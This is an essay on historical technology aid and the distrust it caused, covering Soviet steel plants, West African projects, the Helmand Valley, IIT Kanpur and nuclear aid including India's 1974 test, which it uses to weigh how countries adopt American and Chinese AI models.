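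Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, reported in the spring of 2026 that developers had built well over 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, more than on Google's and Meta's models combined. If a developer in Kampala trains Qwen further to work in Luganda, the result counts as a derivative, and so does a compressed copy that nobody ever uses. Google's total covers only its smaller open models, because its strongest models, Gemini, are hosted. Chinese companies are clearly ahead in what people build on, but the count doesn't show how many farmers or nurses use the results.

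Figures on AI use by country are scarcer. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that about 16 per cent of the world's working-age people had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The share was about 25 per cent in richer countries and 14 per cent in poorer ones, and reached 64 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft, which sells AI, extrapolates from activity on its own software, so its estimates are rough for countries where most people go online by phone.

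The same report estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot had the advantage of being free there, and Huawei promoted it. Outside China, DeepSeek's share was highest in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, almost entirely because American companies do not offer their services there. People in all these places could have adopted DeepSeek without trusting the Chinese government.

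### Whether distrust reduces the use of AI

Between 2023 and 2026 the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell by 22 points. Over roughly the same period ChatGPT, the best-known American AI product, grew from about 100 million weekly users to more than 800 million, most of them outside the United States. If distrust of the United States kept many individuals away from American AI, a useful free service attracted far more. Distrust may still have slowed adoption, since nobody knows how fast ChatGPT would have grown if the United States had stayed popular.

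Distrust may reduce AI uptake less than it reduced vaccination in Pakistan, partly because users can judge a chatbot for themselves. Parents cannot tell from their own child whether a vaccine works, because a healthy child might have stayed healthy without it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think this is why scandals do such harm to vaccination. A programmer, by contrast, finds out within minutes whether a model can fix a bug. But users cannot see whether a provider passes on medical records or whether a model contains a hidden trigger, so distrust is likely to matter more in hospitals, courts and ministries than in homework or coding.

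Distrust affects uptake more when the people who hold it have authority. A few officials who distrusted DeepSeek barred it from government devices across whole countries, and in Italy from the app stores. Millions of individuals would have had to change their minds to reduce its use as much. Public opinion surveys are a poor guide to official bans, which depend on security agencies and on relations with Washington and Beijing.

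Distrust can also lead people to switch suppliers. Alberto Lemma of ODI Global, a British think tank, told Chan and Tang that China's open models let countries rely less on the United States. A company in Jakarta alarmed by the June suspension might download Qwen without thinking any better of Beijing. Total AI use would stay the same, and the shift would look like a victory for Chinese diplomacy.

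In both Pakistan and central Africa, people turned against a whole field of medicine, including doctors and vaccines that had played no part in the original wrong. If a foreign company's AI system leaked patients' records in Nairobi, Kenyans might also avoid a Kenyan system in another clinic. American and Chinese suppliers therefore have an interest in each other's good behaviour, although neither government acknowledges this.

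### What kind of study could tell

In the June suspension, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everybody, but the order was aimed at foreigners, and only they had reason to fear another like it. Researchers could take customers who were using other American models in May and compare how quickly the foreign and American ones moved to Chinese or local models from July onwards. If the two groups had followed similar trends before June and the foreign customers then moved faster, the difference would be a fair estimate of the business American suppliers lost because of the order. OpenRouter and the large cloud companies hold the necessary records. A rival's new release could bias the comparison if it appealed more to customers abroad, so it would help to look separately at countries where that release was unavailable.

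An experiment would give cleaner evidence. Researchers have already varied the donor's name in experiments that compare national with multilateral aid. For AI, a farm advice service could randomly assign each farmer to a Chinese or an American model of similar quality, and tell a random half of each group where the model came from. This would require no deception. The service would then record who was still using the model after three months, because people often try a new thing once out of politeness.

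If half of the farmers who were told nothing kept using it, the researchers would need about 1,600 farmers in each of the four groups, or 6,300 in all, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 5 percentage points among those who were told. They would need about twice as many to tell whether the Chinese name put off 5 points more people than the American one. Either number would be higher if whole villages had to share a model.

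The service could also charge some of the farmers a small fee, again at random. If learning that a model is Chinese reduces use as much as a fee of ten shillings a month does, a small discount of about that amount would make up for the distrust. If no affordable discount brings the farmers back, the supplier needs a different remedy.

Such an experiment could not include governments, because there are too few of them and none would let a researcher assign its supplier at random. The best available evidence for ministries is their contracts. Researchers could check whether governments that renewed contracts with American providers after June 2026 asked for new exit rights, shorter terms or a second supplier, and whether governments that buy from Chinese companies ask for the same.

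## Equipment, training and local control

Recipients also judged a donor by its equipment, and its talk of independence sounded fairly honest when local staff could run, repair and alter the machines. But when every fault required a foreign engineer, people who already suspected the donor of wanting to keep them dependent took this as proof, even if the real cause was haste or a poor contract.

Nehru visited the steelworks at Anshan, in north-east China, while Soviet engineers were rebuilding it. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) reports that he found Chinese experts running the whole plant, and complained that in India the British and Americans never let Indians manage the most important machinery. His hosts presumably showed him what they wanted him to see. But his complaint helps explain why it was awkward for the United States Steel Corporation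 to recommend American management at Bokaro some years later.

### Soviet steel plants in China, with and without training

Giorcelli and Li's research is the best evidence on how much training helped. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to build copies of its factories in China, including 20 steel projects made up of 304 plants. Each plant was supposed to get new Soviet machinery and blueprints, and then Soviet specialists for about three years. The specialists taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as how the machines worked. They taught supervisors to plan production, use statistics to check quality, and inspect the machines before handing them to the next shift.

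Most of this aid came late. When the Soviet Union recalled its specialists from China and stopped deliveries in July 1960, 98 plants had received machines and training and 91 had received only machines. The other 115 had received neither and kept using the old Chinese equipment they had installed while waiting.

Giorcelli and Li give good reasons to think that officials did not send the specialists to the most promising plants first. If they had, comparing these groups would prove little. Each plant was a copy of a particular Soviet one, so its machines were of little use elsewhere. The specialists had prepared to work on those machines, and their interpreters had learned the vocabulary of a single project. The delays came from fires, floods and railway accidents on the Soviet side, and from interpreters who needed longer than expected to learn Chinese. In the year before the Soviet help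 was due, the three groups made similar amounts of steel, of similar quality, with similar workforces. Their output had followed the same trend over the previous five years. After 1960 the government did not favour any group with extra raw materials, loans or easier targets.

Three copies of a blast furnace plant in Volgograd, which were meant to be identical, show how much depended on luck. The economist M. Gardner Clark described them after visiting China in the early 1960s.

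| Plant | Soviet furnace | Soviet training | What Clark saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baotou | Shipped in 1957 | Yes, from 1958 | Systematic quality control and good steel |
| Tangshan | Shipped in 1957 | No, because Moscow recalled the team before it got there | Workers copying Soviet designs "without thinking", and a great deal of scrap |
| Taiyuan | No, because a fire destroyed it | No | An impressive building full of outdated machinery |

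Across all 304 plants, machines alone helped only for a time. For the first two years, plants that received only machines made no more steel than those that received nothing, probably because their workers were still struggling to operate the machines. After seven years they were 12 per cent ahead. Their lead then shrank, and after about 20 years Giorcelli and Li could no longer detect it.

Plants with both machines and training were 8 per cent ahead of the machine-only plants within two years, 19 per cent ahead after 20 years and 49 per cent ahead after 40. The 40-year gap is equivalent to growing about one percentage point faster each year, which a manager could easily overlook.

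The trained plants gained mainly because they kept changing their processes and equipment. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with foreign suppliers, these plants made more high-quality steel, developed new processes and eventually replaced the Soviet machines with modern ones. The machine-only plants did no better on these measures than the plants that had received nothing. After China opened to trade in 1978, the trained plants depended less on Western machinery and exported more high-quality steel. Their suppliers and customers also became more productive, while those of the machine-only plants did not.

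The figures come from a command economy where managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that the industry's own experts had checked, and they measured tons of steel, which are hard to fake when another factory is expecting delivery. Beijing also had a motive to play down Soviet help after its quarrel with Moscow, which would make the measured effect too small. A more serious limit is that no plant received training without machines, so the effect of training alone is unknown. China was also under a Western embargo for most of the first 20 years. In a more open country, a plant that received only machines might have hired the missing expertise and kept its lead longer.

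Training had another advantage for a government that feared a cut-off, because the donor could not take it back. The Soviet specialists took their technical papers home in 1960, but the engineers they had taught stayed.

### Soviet projects in Guinea and Ghana

Guinea was supposed to show the rest of Africa what Soviet help could do. In 1959 Moscow granted it a credit of 140 million roubles, under an agreement that Soviet specialists would visit and draw up the list of projects. *The rise and fall of the 'Soviet Model of Development'* (Iandolo, 2012), which draws on Soviet and Ghanaian archives, reports that the list soon caused trouble because President Sékou Touré insisted on spending Soviet money on a large stadium, a presidential palace and the refurbishment of Conakry's airport. Soviet officials thought these projects did little for the economy, and blamed rising costs and delays on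 the Guineans' lack of initiative and expertise.

The Guineans had complaints of their own. *Review of Iandolo, Alessandro, Arrested Development* (Loyd 2024) summarises the argument of Iandolo's later book that the leaders of Guinea, Ghana and Mali had hoped for grand industrial projects and that Moscow steered them towards farming and light industry. This may have been sensible advice for countries with few engineers. But it came from a government that boasted of having industrialised at great speed, so a suspicious listener could easily think the Soviet Union was keeping the better path for itself.

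In *The Soviet Union as a Development Actor in West Africa* (Hošman, 2023), an interview about the book, Iandolo says that projects usually took longer and cost more than planned, and that neither side would accept responsibility. He also describes Soviet attitudes to the West Africans as patronising and often racist. John Morrow, the first American ambassador to Guinea, recalled in *Soviet Shortsightedness* (1968) that the Soviet embassy did not hire a single Guinean despite widespread unemployment, and that Guineans took this as a sign of distrust. He also remembered riding through Conakry with other diplomats in a sweltering Czechoslovak bus whose windows barely opened. Morrow enjoyed his rivals' embarrassments, but he was hard on his own government too.

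The most famous story about Soviet aid to Guinea is that Moscow sent snowploughs. Time, in *Guinea*, described them on Conakry's docks, and NBC's *N.B.C trade releases* (1963) advertised a commentary by the journalist Elie Abel that used them as proof that Soviet aid could go badly wrong. The story was therefore circulating at the time, but both outlets were American, and it suited American readers. Morrow confirmed in his chapter that the communist countries had sent inferior goods, but did not mention snowploughs. Nobody appears to have traced an order or a shipping record, so the story is best treated as an unconfirmed press report. A reporter might also have mistaken a tractor with a front blade for a snowplough.

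Ghana's Soviet airliners are a better example of equipment that did not suit its owner. Burnham (2022), in *Comparing the Aid Diplomacy of the People’s Republic of China*, writes that their engines needed an overhaul after 300 hours of flying, against 2,000 for a comparable Western engine, and that only Moscow could do the work. An aircraft flying six hours a day would reach that limit in 50 days. Ghana also had to pay the Soviet crews. By 1962 it had grounded six of its eight Ilyushins. The engine figures come from a British Foreign Office file on Ghanaian dissatisfaction with communist aid, whose compilers were looking for bad news, but the grounding also appears in American records.

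In 1961 Kwame Nkrumah asked for a Soviet specialist to run each of Ghana's new state farms for three years and then hand over to a trained Ghanaian. Moscow refused without giving a reason. The historian Sergey Mazov thinks Soviet officials could not promise to make Ghanaian farms profitable when about half of their own state farms lost money. They could hardly admit this, since state farms were central to the model they were promoting. A Ghanaian government committee concluded in 1962 that the aid agreements were mainly a way to sell machinery.

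China's 1960 agreement with Guinea said that its specialists should live no better than Guineans of the same rank, while Soviet specialists in several African countries had their own housing compounds, schools and shops. In Mali, five Chinese agricultural experts worked in the fields beside their trainees, some of whom had at first stood and watched. The account of how well this went comes from the Chinese team's own report. But China chose small projects that needed a lot of labour and little machinery, such as tea plantations, which local staff had a reasonable chance of running. It also delivered far less than the Soviet Union, and Burnham found that the gap between what it promised and what African governments received grew during the decade.

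### The Helmand Valley in Afghanistan

The Americans also struggled to fit their work to local conditions in southern Afghanistan. Morrison Knudsen, the Idaho company that built the dams and canals in the Helmand Valley, was experienced and had worked on the Hoover Dam. By 1953 the company had finished two large dams and a long canal, and the Afghan government was settling nomads and landless families on newly irrigated desert.

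The construction was sound, but farms in some of the new settlements soon failed. In places, a hard layer under thin soil stopped the irrigation water from draining away. The groundwater rose towards the surface and evaporated, leaving a white crust of salt on the fields. Thorough soil surveys would have found the hard layer, and drains would have carried off much of the water, but the planners had skimped on both to save money and time. Afghan officials shared in these choices, so the Americans do not deserve all the blame. The settlers who lost their crops had no part in the decisions, and many left.

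In 1952 the government created the Helmand Valley Authority to run the scheme, modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency that managed dams and farming across several states. It was an Afghan body, but it depended heavily on American advisers and money, and farmers could not influence the main decisions. Afghan villages had traditionally chosen their own water master, who shared out the water and organised the cleaning of the channels, and farmers could argue with him much more easily than with an authority that had foreign advisers.

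In the 1960s advisers proposed to level the land with bulldozers and redistribute it in large, even plots, which would have meant moving people off it. According to the historian Nick Cullather, farmers met the bulldozers with rifles. The advisers were probably right about the engineering, since level fields drain better. But the farmers had little reason to trust that they would get equally good land back, because the same authority had put earlier settlers on salty ground.

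One part of the scheme survived because Afghans had learned to maintain it. In 1975 the United States paid for two turbines at the Kajakai dam, and Afghan engineers kept them running, on and off, through decades of war, often with improvised parts. But they needed foreign help with a third turbine, which British troops escorted through Taliban territory in 2008. It did not produce electricity until 2016, after foreign contractors had returned to install it.

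### The Indian Institute of Technology at Kanpur

India accepted a great deal of American help with its engineering institute at Kanpur without giving up control. The government opened the institute at the end of the 1950s as one of a group of five. The Soviet Union helped with the one in Bombay, West Germany with Madras and Britain with Delhi, so India spread its dependence in engineering education among several countries, as it had in steel.

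Nine American universities, including MIT, Princeton and Berkeley, worked with Kanpur from 1962 to 1972 in a USAID-funded programme. More than a hundred American academics taught there, for anywhere from a few months to a couple of years. They brought laboratory equipment, books and an IBM computer, which the institute used from 1963 to teach some of the first programming courses in India. Dozens of Indian staff also spent time at the American universities.

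Indians made the decisions, with American advice. An Indian law set out how the institutes would be governed, the Indian government paid the staff, and the director, P. K. Kelkar, hired the teachers. Many were young Indians with doctorates from American or British universities, who needed no interpreter and could tell an American professor that a course would not work. They adopted American practices they liked, such as semesters and frequent tests, along with plenty of basic science. Like the training Soviet specialists gave engineers at Baotou, the teaching prepared people for machines that did not yet exist.

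The programme ended in 1972, soon after the Bangladesh war brought relations between India and the United States to one of their lowest points. By then Indian staff could teach the courses, and the institute carried on. If Americans had been running it, their departure might have looked like the Soviet recall of experts from China.

Kanpur was an unusually favourable case. It chose from the best students in a very large country and received more money and attention than an ordinary college, so its success does not prove that the same arrangement would work elsewhere. Many graduates also emigrated, often to the United States, and critics in India complained that taxpayers were training engineers for American companies. But the graduates chose to leave, and neither donor nor recipient had planned for them to do so.

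### Sunflower and the right to modify a model

Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, released a set of models called Sunflower in October 2025. Most leading models handle Swahili or Yoruba far better than the languages of smaller African communities. *Sunflower* (2026), the paper describing the work, argues for building models region by region and uses Uganda as the test case. A sample prompt in the earlier version of the paper asks in a Ugandan language how to apply for a passport.

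Sunbird built its models by downloading Alibaba's Qwen 3 and training it further in two stages. First it trained the model to predict the next word in a large body of Ugandan-language text, so that the model absorbed some of the vocabulary and grammar. Then it trained the model on examples of questions and good answers, so that it would follow instructions in those languages. According to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-32B*, the larger version covers 31 Ugandan languages and translated them more accurately than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sunbird ran that test itself, and both rivals are now old, so newer hosted models may have closed the gap.

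The right to modify the model also let Sunbird compress it. The smaller Sunflower model has about 15 billion parameters. They take up about 30 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits each, but less than 8 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a good laptop can hold. According to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B-GGUF*, the compressed copy is less precise but runs without a specialised graphics processor. A clinic with a poor internet connection could use it.

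Sunbird chose Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, for some of its newer work. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, writes that the smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who cannot read well. Munga concludes that African developers choose a model for what it can do, and that their use of Qwen should not be mistaken for choosing China.

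Sunbird still uses Qwen alongside Gemma. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* describes a preview model for text and speech in 69 African languages, and its *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* describes a text model for 67, built on a newer Qwen. Sunbird could work with both because its most valuable assets were its local-language text, its tests and its staff's experience, none of which belonged to Alibaba or Google. Similarly, when Soviet machines wore out at Chinese steel plants with trained staff, the engineers knew enough to choose replacements. Ghana had no such choice with an engine that only Moscow could overhaul.

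Customers have less room to adapt a hosted model. They can write instructions for it, connect it to their documents, and sometimes pay the provider to train it on their examples. But the adapted version stays on the provider's computers and is lost if the account closes. The provider also decides which languages to support, and has little commercial reason to spend money on one with a few hundred thousand speakers.

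Sunflower's independence has limits. In *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*, Uganda's Ministry of ICT presented it as "built by Ugandans, for Ugandans", but this is true only of the adaptation, not of the base model, Qwen. Sunbird can teach Qwen a language but does not know how to build a comparable base model, and would need far more money and computers to try. If Qwen contained a hidden fault, training it on Ugandan text might leave the fault in place.

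Use also seems modest so far. In August 2026 Hugging Face listed several hundred downloads for each of Sunbird AI's two newer models, although this leaves out people who use them through an app. Crane AI Labs, also in Kampala, takes a similar approach. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* presents its model, which is also based on Gemma and works offline on cheap phones. Google has an interest in publicising it, and in having African developers adapt Google's models rather than another company's.

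### Does teaching people to use a hosted product count as know-how?

The Tech Prosperity Corps, the Peace Corps programme that accompanies American AI exports, will test this question if its volunteers arrive in significant numbers. The Peace Corps wants them to work mainly on applications, the part of an AI package that users see. In its farming example, a country buys a system that monitors crops with drones and sensors, and volunteers show farmers and operators how to use it to decide when to irrigate and fertilise. This would teach people to run a product but not to repair it, and they could improve it only as far as the supplier allowed.

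Other assignments go further. Volunteers in agricultural offices may set up ways to check and refine training data, and those in health offices may develop models with local staff, using the American technology the country has bought. Staff who learned to do this well could apply much of what they learned to a competitor's model. This work is also close to what Sunbird does.

Volunteers would have at most two years on the job, compared with about three for the Soviet specialists in China. Many will be recent graduates, although experienced engineers can help them online for 5 to 15 hours a week. Their inexperience is a weaker objection than it seems, because the Soviet specialists had often only just learned to operate the new machines themselves. Whether the volunteers will teach local staff how a system works and how to tell when it is wrong matters more, and the published examples cover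 adoption more than this kind of teaching.

Many useful skills don't involve repairs. A nurse who can use an ultrasound machine well is valuable to a clinic without being able to repair it. People can also use a hosted model to understand their mistakes, write software, and learn how to adapt an open-weight model, which they couldn't do with a Soviet furnace. A country that kept its people off hosted products to stay independent would probably end up with less know-how.

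But a country needs at least some people who can do more than use the product. The useful skills to teach them are collecting local data, testing a model's answers against cases that local doctors or agronomists have already judged, and moving a service from one model to another. The country doesn't need many such people. Sunbird is a small organisation, and Kanpur began with a few dozen teachers. Training in how to operate one company's product would be of little use if the company withdrew, whether the product is Huawei's equipment or an American health application.

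A ministry can check what its training has achieved by having local staff move one clinic's service to a different supplier's model for a week without outside help. If they can do it, they have gained some know-how, and the ministry has a stronger position when the contract comes up for renewal. If they have to call the supplier, the ministry has bought only a service and should set aside money for when it ends.

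## Civilian aid turned to military and other unintended uses

Staff who can run and adapt a technology without foreign help can also use it for purposes the donor would not have funded. Such diversion gave donors their own reasons for distrust. Nuclear technology is the clearest case. A reactor that trains physicists or generates electricity also produces plutonium, which a country can extract and use to make a bomb.

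### The Atoms for Peace bargain

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if every country accepted an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected this proposal, the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. One concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

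President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to a new agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". That would leave both superpowers less for weapons. Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

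The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never became a large uranium bank. Most nuclear aid went directly from one government to another. The United States signed agreements with about forty countries, trained their scientists, and offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000. In return, recipients promised to use the aid only for peaceful purposes, and most accepted some form of inspection.

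Both superpowers expected nuclear help to give them influence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), by Nicholas Miller of Dartmouth College, quotes a 1957 National Security Council report predicting that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its clients' programmes. In a series of essays, Hatz and a co-author describe Atoms for Peace as both a "grand bargain" and a Cold War strategy, and say that in some cases it sped up the spread of nuclear weapons.

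### India's 1974 test

Canada agreed in the mid-1950s to give India a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canada's reactor sales, puts the cost at about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. The reactor, named CIRUS for Canada-India Reactor, United States, started up at Trombay, near Bombay, in July 1960.

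India promised both countries that it would use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement defined "peaceful", mentioned explosives or gave the supplier a serious right of inspection. The agreements also did not forbid India to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and it then built its own plant at Trombay to do so, using a method that American scientists had published.

The suppliers began to worry in the late 1960s. Canadian officials discovered in 1968 that India might be working on a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington that publishes declassified documents. In November 1970 the United States told India that using the plutonium in any explosive, even one for peaceful purposes, would break their agreement. According to Firstpost, an Indian news site citing the same documents, Indian officials answered that they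 did not intend to develop weapons but were free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to Indira Gandhi with a similar warning in 1971, and she declined to discuss a hypothetical case.

On 18 May 1974 India set off a device made with CIRUS plutonium under the desert in Rajasthan, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The description sounded more plausible then than it does now. The United States had tested nuclear explosives for digging harbours and releasing natural gas, and the Soviet Union was using them for similar work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised that other countries would share the benefits of peaceful explosions. Indians could fairly ask why their test was not accepted as peaceful when American tests in Nevada were.

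The United States and Canada answered that a device able to dig a harbour can also destroy a city, so a promise of peaceful use had to exclude nuclear explosives of every kind. Technically, this was the stronger argument. But the United States had first made it to India about ten years after supplying the heavy water, and India had never accepted it. The treaty banned "other nuclear explosive devices" for countries without nuclear weapons, which is one reason India refused to sign it.

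India therefore kept to its own reading of its contracts, but ignored two clear warnings that the other parties understood them differently. Its later conduct supports the suppliers' suspicions. It never used a nuclear explosion for engineering, and it openly tested weapons in 1998. Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientific team, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. In 2006, the American arms control expert Joseph Cirincione argued that India had cheated on its promise to Canada and said that India now admitted to having tested a weapon design, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

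Canada suspended its nuclear help within days of the test and ended it in 1976. That year the State Department admitted that American heavy water had probably been in the reactor, after telling Congress that it had not. The suppliers also tightened their rules, which led to the American law that cut off fuel for Tarapur, a power station India had never used for weapons.

### Does civilian nuclear help spread nuclear weapons?

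In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether civilian nuclear aid generally leads to weapons, using more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. This held even for aid that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

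It is hard to tell whether aid led countries to seek a bomb, because donors and recipients chose each other. In a companion article, Fuhrmann found that suppliers mostly helped allies, democracies and the enemies of their enemies. Many of those countries had dangerous neighbours and might have wanted a bomb even without the aid. Some may have signed agreements because they already wanted one. His book covers American help to Iran under the Shah and Soviet help to Libya, according to a summary from the Rising Powers Initiative. In both countries, the aid could equally have been a cause or a result of the government's ambitions.

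*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010) is an exchange of letters in the same journal, in which Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues challenged Fuhrmann and he replied. In a book published that year, Kroenig traced the danger to a narrower category of help, namely bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. If he is right, a donor can train physicists at fairly low risk as long as it withholds these. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that countries receiving technical aid from the IAEA on producing and processing nuclear fuel were more likely to seek weapons. This was awkward for the agency, which also inspects for diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011), a review of the field, Sagan judged that researchers still lacked robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear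 power and weapons are related.

Miller studied the same question using power reactors instead of agreements. He counted a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction, and asked whether such countries were more likely than others to start seeking nuclear weapons in a given year.

| Miller's comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
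|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting to seek weapons, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, counting only reactors already running | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that succeeded | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which the United States imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

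Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrial, so the first row alone doesn't show that energy programmes lead to weapons. Once Miller allowed for this, the odds of starting a weapons programme were only about 1.4 times as high with an energy programme, which he could not distinguish from no effect. An industrial base raised the odds about sevenfold. Twenty-eight countries had energy programmes and never sought weapons. Of the countries that did seek them, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

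The percentages rest on little evidence. There were 15 starts of a weapons programme in about 6,200 country-years (one country observed for one year), and four of them were in countries with a reactor running or under construction. Before Miller allows for industry, his result is near-significant, but it is no longer so if Iran alone is dropped from the data. If the estimate of 1.4 is about as imprecise as that earlier one, the true figure could be anywhere from below 0.5 to above 4. Miller is right that the data do not show a large effect, but they cannot rule one out either.

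The two findings are also easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. CIRUS, a research reactor, would count as aid in Fuhrmann's data but not as an energy programme in Miller's. More than twenty countries signed agreements related to nuclear power without starting to build a power station. It is quite possible that scientific training and research reactors helped some governments towards a bomb, while large power stations held others back.

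Miller suggests two ways in which a nuclear power programme could hinder a weapons project. A power programme buys parts from foreign companies, employs scientists whom spies can watch, and usually comes with inspections, so other governments are more likely to notice a weapons project alongside it. It also makes sanctions more painful, because most power reactors need imported fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear work, most said Taiwan had to accept, because it expected to get half its electricity from reactors that ran on American fuel. Sweden had planned to combine power and weapons, but in the early 1960s its engineers found that American-fuelled reactors were cheaper. Those reactors came with American inspections, and Washington had kept the fuel cheap partly to encourage countries to choose them.

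The evidence on detection comes from 60 declassified assessments of 15 countries, and governments do not choose at random what to declassify. Detection also depends on how much attention a government pays. India's test surprised the American government, partly because the Nixon administration had given the programme low priority and felt "no sense of urgency" about it (Burr, in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*). Closer attention also produced more false alarms. American analysts overestimated the weapons programme in 48 per cent of their assessments of countries with reactors, compared with 15 per cent of their assessments of other countries.

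### American police training

Diversion was harder to define when the aid consisted of skills. From 1962, USAID's Office of Public Safety trained and equipped foreign police forces. Several thousand officers attended its academy in Washington, and its advisers worked with many more in their own countries. Officials argued that well-trained police would use tear gas where an army would use bullets. They also wanted police who could deal with communist movements before they grew.

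Brazil was one of the largest recipients of American police training. The military seized power there in 1964, and after 1968 the police and the army routinely tortured political prisoners. In South Vietnam, American advisers worked with a prison service that kept inmates shackled in tiny cells on Con Son island. Visiting members of Congress exposed the conditions in 1970. The same year, guerrillas in Uruguay kidnapped and killed Dan Mitrione, the head of the American police mission, and accused him of teaching torture. A Cuban agent who had worked with him later supported the charge, and American officials denied it. Congress banned most foreign police training in December 1974, seven months after India's nuclear test.

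Nobody could trace police skills to their source as physicists could trace plutonium to a reactor. Police in Brazil and Uruguay had beaten suspects long before the Americans arrived, and many of the lessons concerned traffic, fingerprints and radio. But the US government knew about the torture in Brazil and continued the programme for some time. Diversion means a use the donor did not intend, and a donor's claim that aid was diverted is weak if it knows how a government uses the help and keeps providing it. East German advisers who helped Ethiopia's military government build up its security service from the late 1970s had an even weaker claim, since their own service existed to watch political opponents.

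In Brazil, the distrust came from students, priests and trade unionists, who had reason to resent the donor, while the generals were content with the help. A government's acceptance of aid can therefore hide much public distrust, which may surface when the government falls.

### Why safeguards also cause distrust

Inspections are the obvious remedy for diversion, but a newly independent country may see them as the old control under a new name. India's Homi Bhabha made this objection in 1956, when governments were negotiating the IAEA's statute. He pointed out that countries needing help would be inspected, while the nuclear powers would inspect others without facing inspection themselves. India was protecting its own freedom of action, as its 1974 nuclear test showed, but Bhabha described the plan accurately.

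Recipients also noticed that suppliers changed the rules when they became inconvenient. In the 1970s the United States pressed France, West Germany and others not to sell plutonium or enrichment plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each buyer had said the plants were for electricity. That was hard to believe of a country with one or two reactors, though a government that wanted only electricity would have said the same thing. Washington's suspicions were often justified, but they still seemed insulting to the buyers.

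An invented example shows why this matters to the donor as well. Suppose a supplier helps 100 countries, and five of them would divert the help if nobody checked. Inspections stop four out of five diversions, so if every country accepts them, only one diverts. Now suppose that 20 countries object and go to a rival supplier that does not inspect. If those 20 are much like the rest, about two countries divert in all, still far fewer than five. But if the 20 include all five that were planning to divert, the inspections have stopped nobody, and 15 honest countries have left as well.

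Safeguards therefore work best when rival suppliers ask for the same ones. The Soviet Union evidently thought so too, since it joined the United States and five other countries in forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's nuclear test. This was a rare agreement between the superpowers not to compete, and many poorer countries disliked it because it removed the competition that had improved their terms elsewhere.

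The United States has since lost much of its share of the reactor market, mainly to Russia. In the policy brief *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Miller (2017) advises Washington to stop insisting that customers formally give up enrichment and plutonium extraction, because they can buy from Russia without making that promise. The United Arab Emirates made the promise in 2009, and later gave up Chinese equipment to get American AI chips. Few other governments have wanted to go that far.

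A donor can make safeguards less humiliating by accepting them too. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA's inspectors. The offer had little practical value, since the United States already had thousands of bombs and kept its military plants closed. But it addressed a complaint from Japan and West Germany that inspectors would see their companies' technology and not that of American companies.

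### What a supplier can see and stop

A company that hosts an AI model can look for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither when others run the model from openly released weights. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for protests against China in Western countries. They had used ChatGPT to help with the code and the sales material. The tool itself appeared to run on a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, which had no way to cut off their access.

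Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said this was unauthorised, and had no way to stop it. Within days it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta was entitled to choose its customers, but an Indian reader might have seen a familiar double standard. The superpowers had called some of their own nuclear explosions peaceful, while others doubted India when it said the same of its own.

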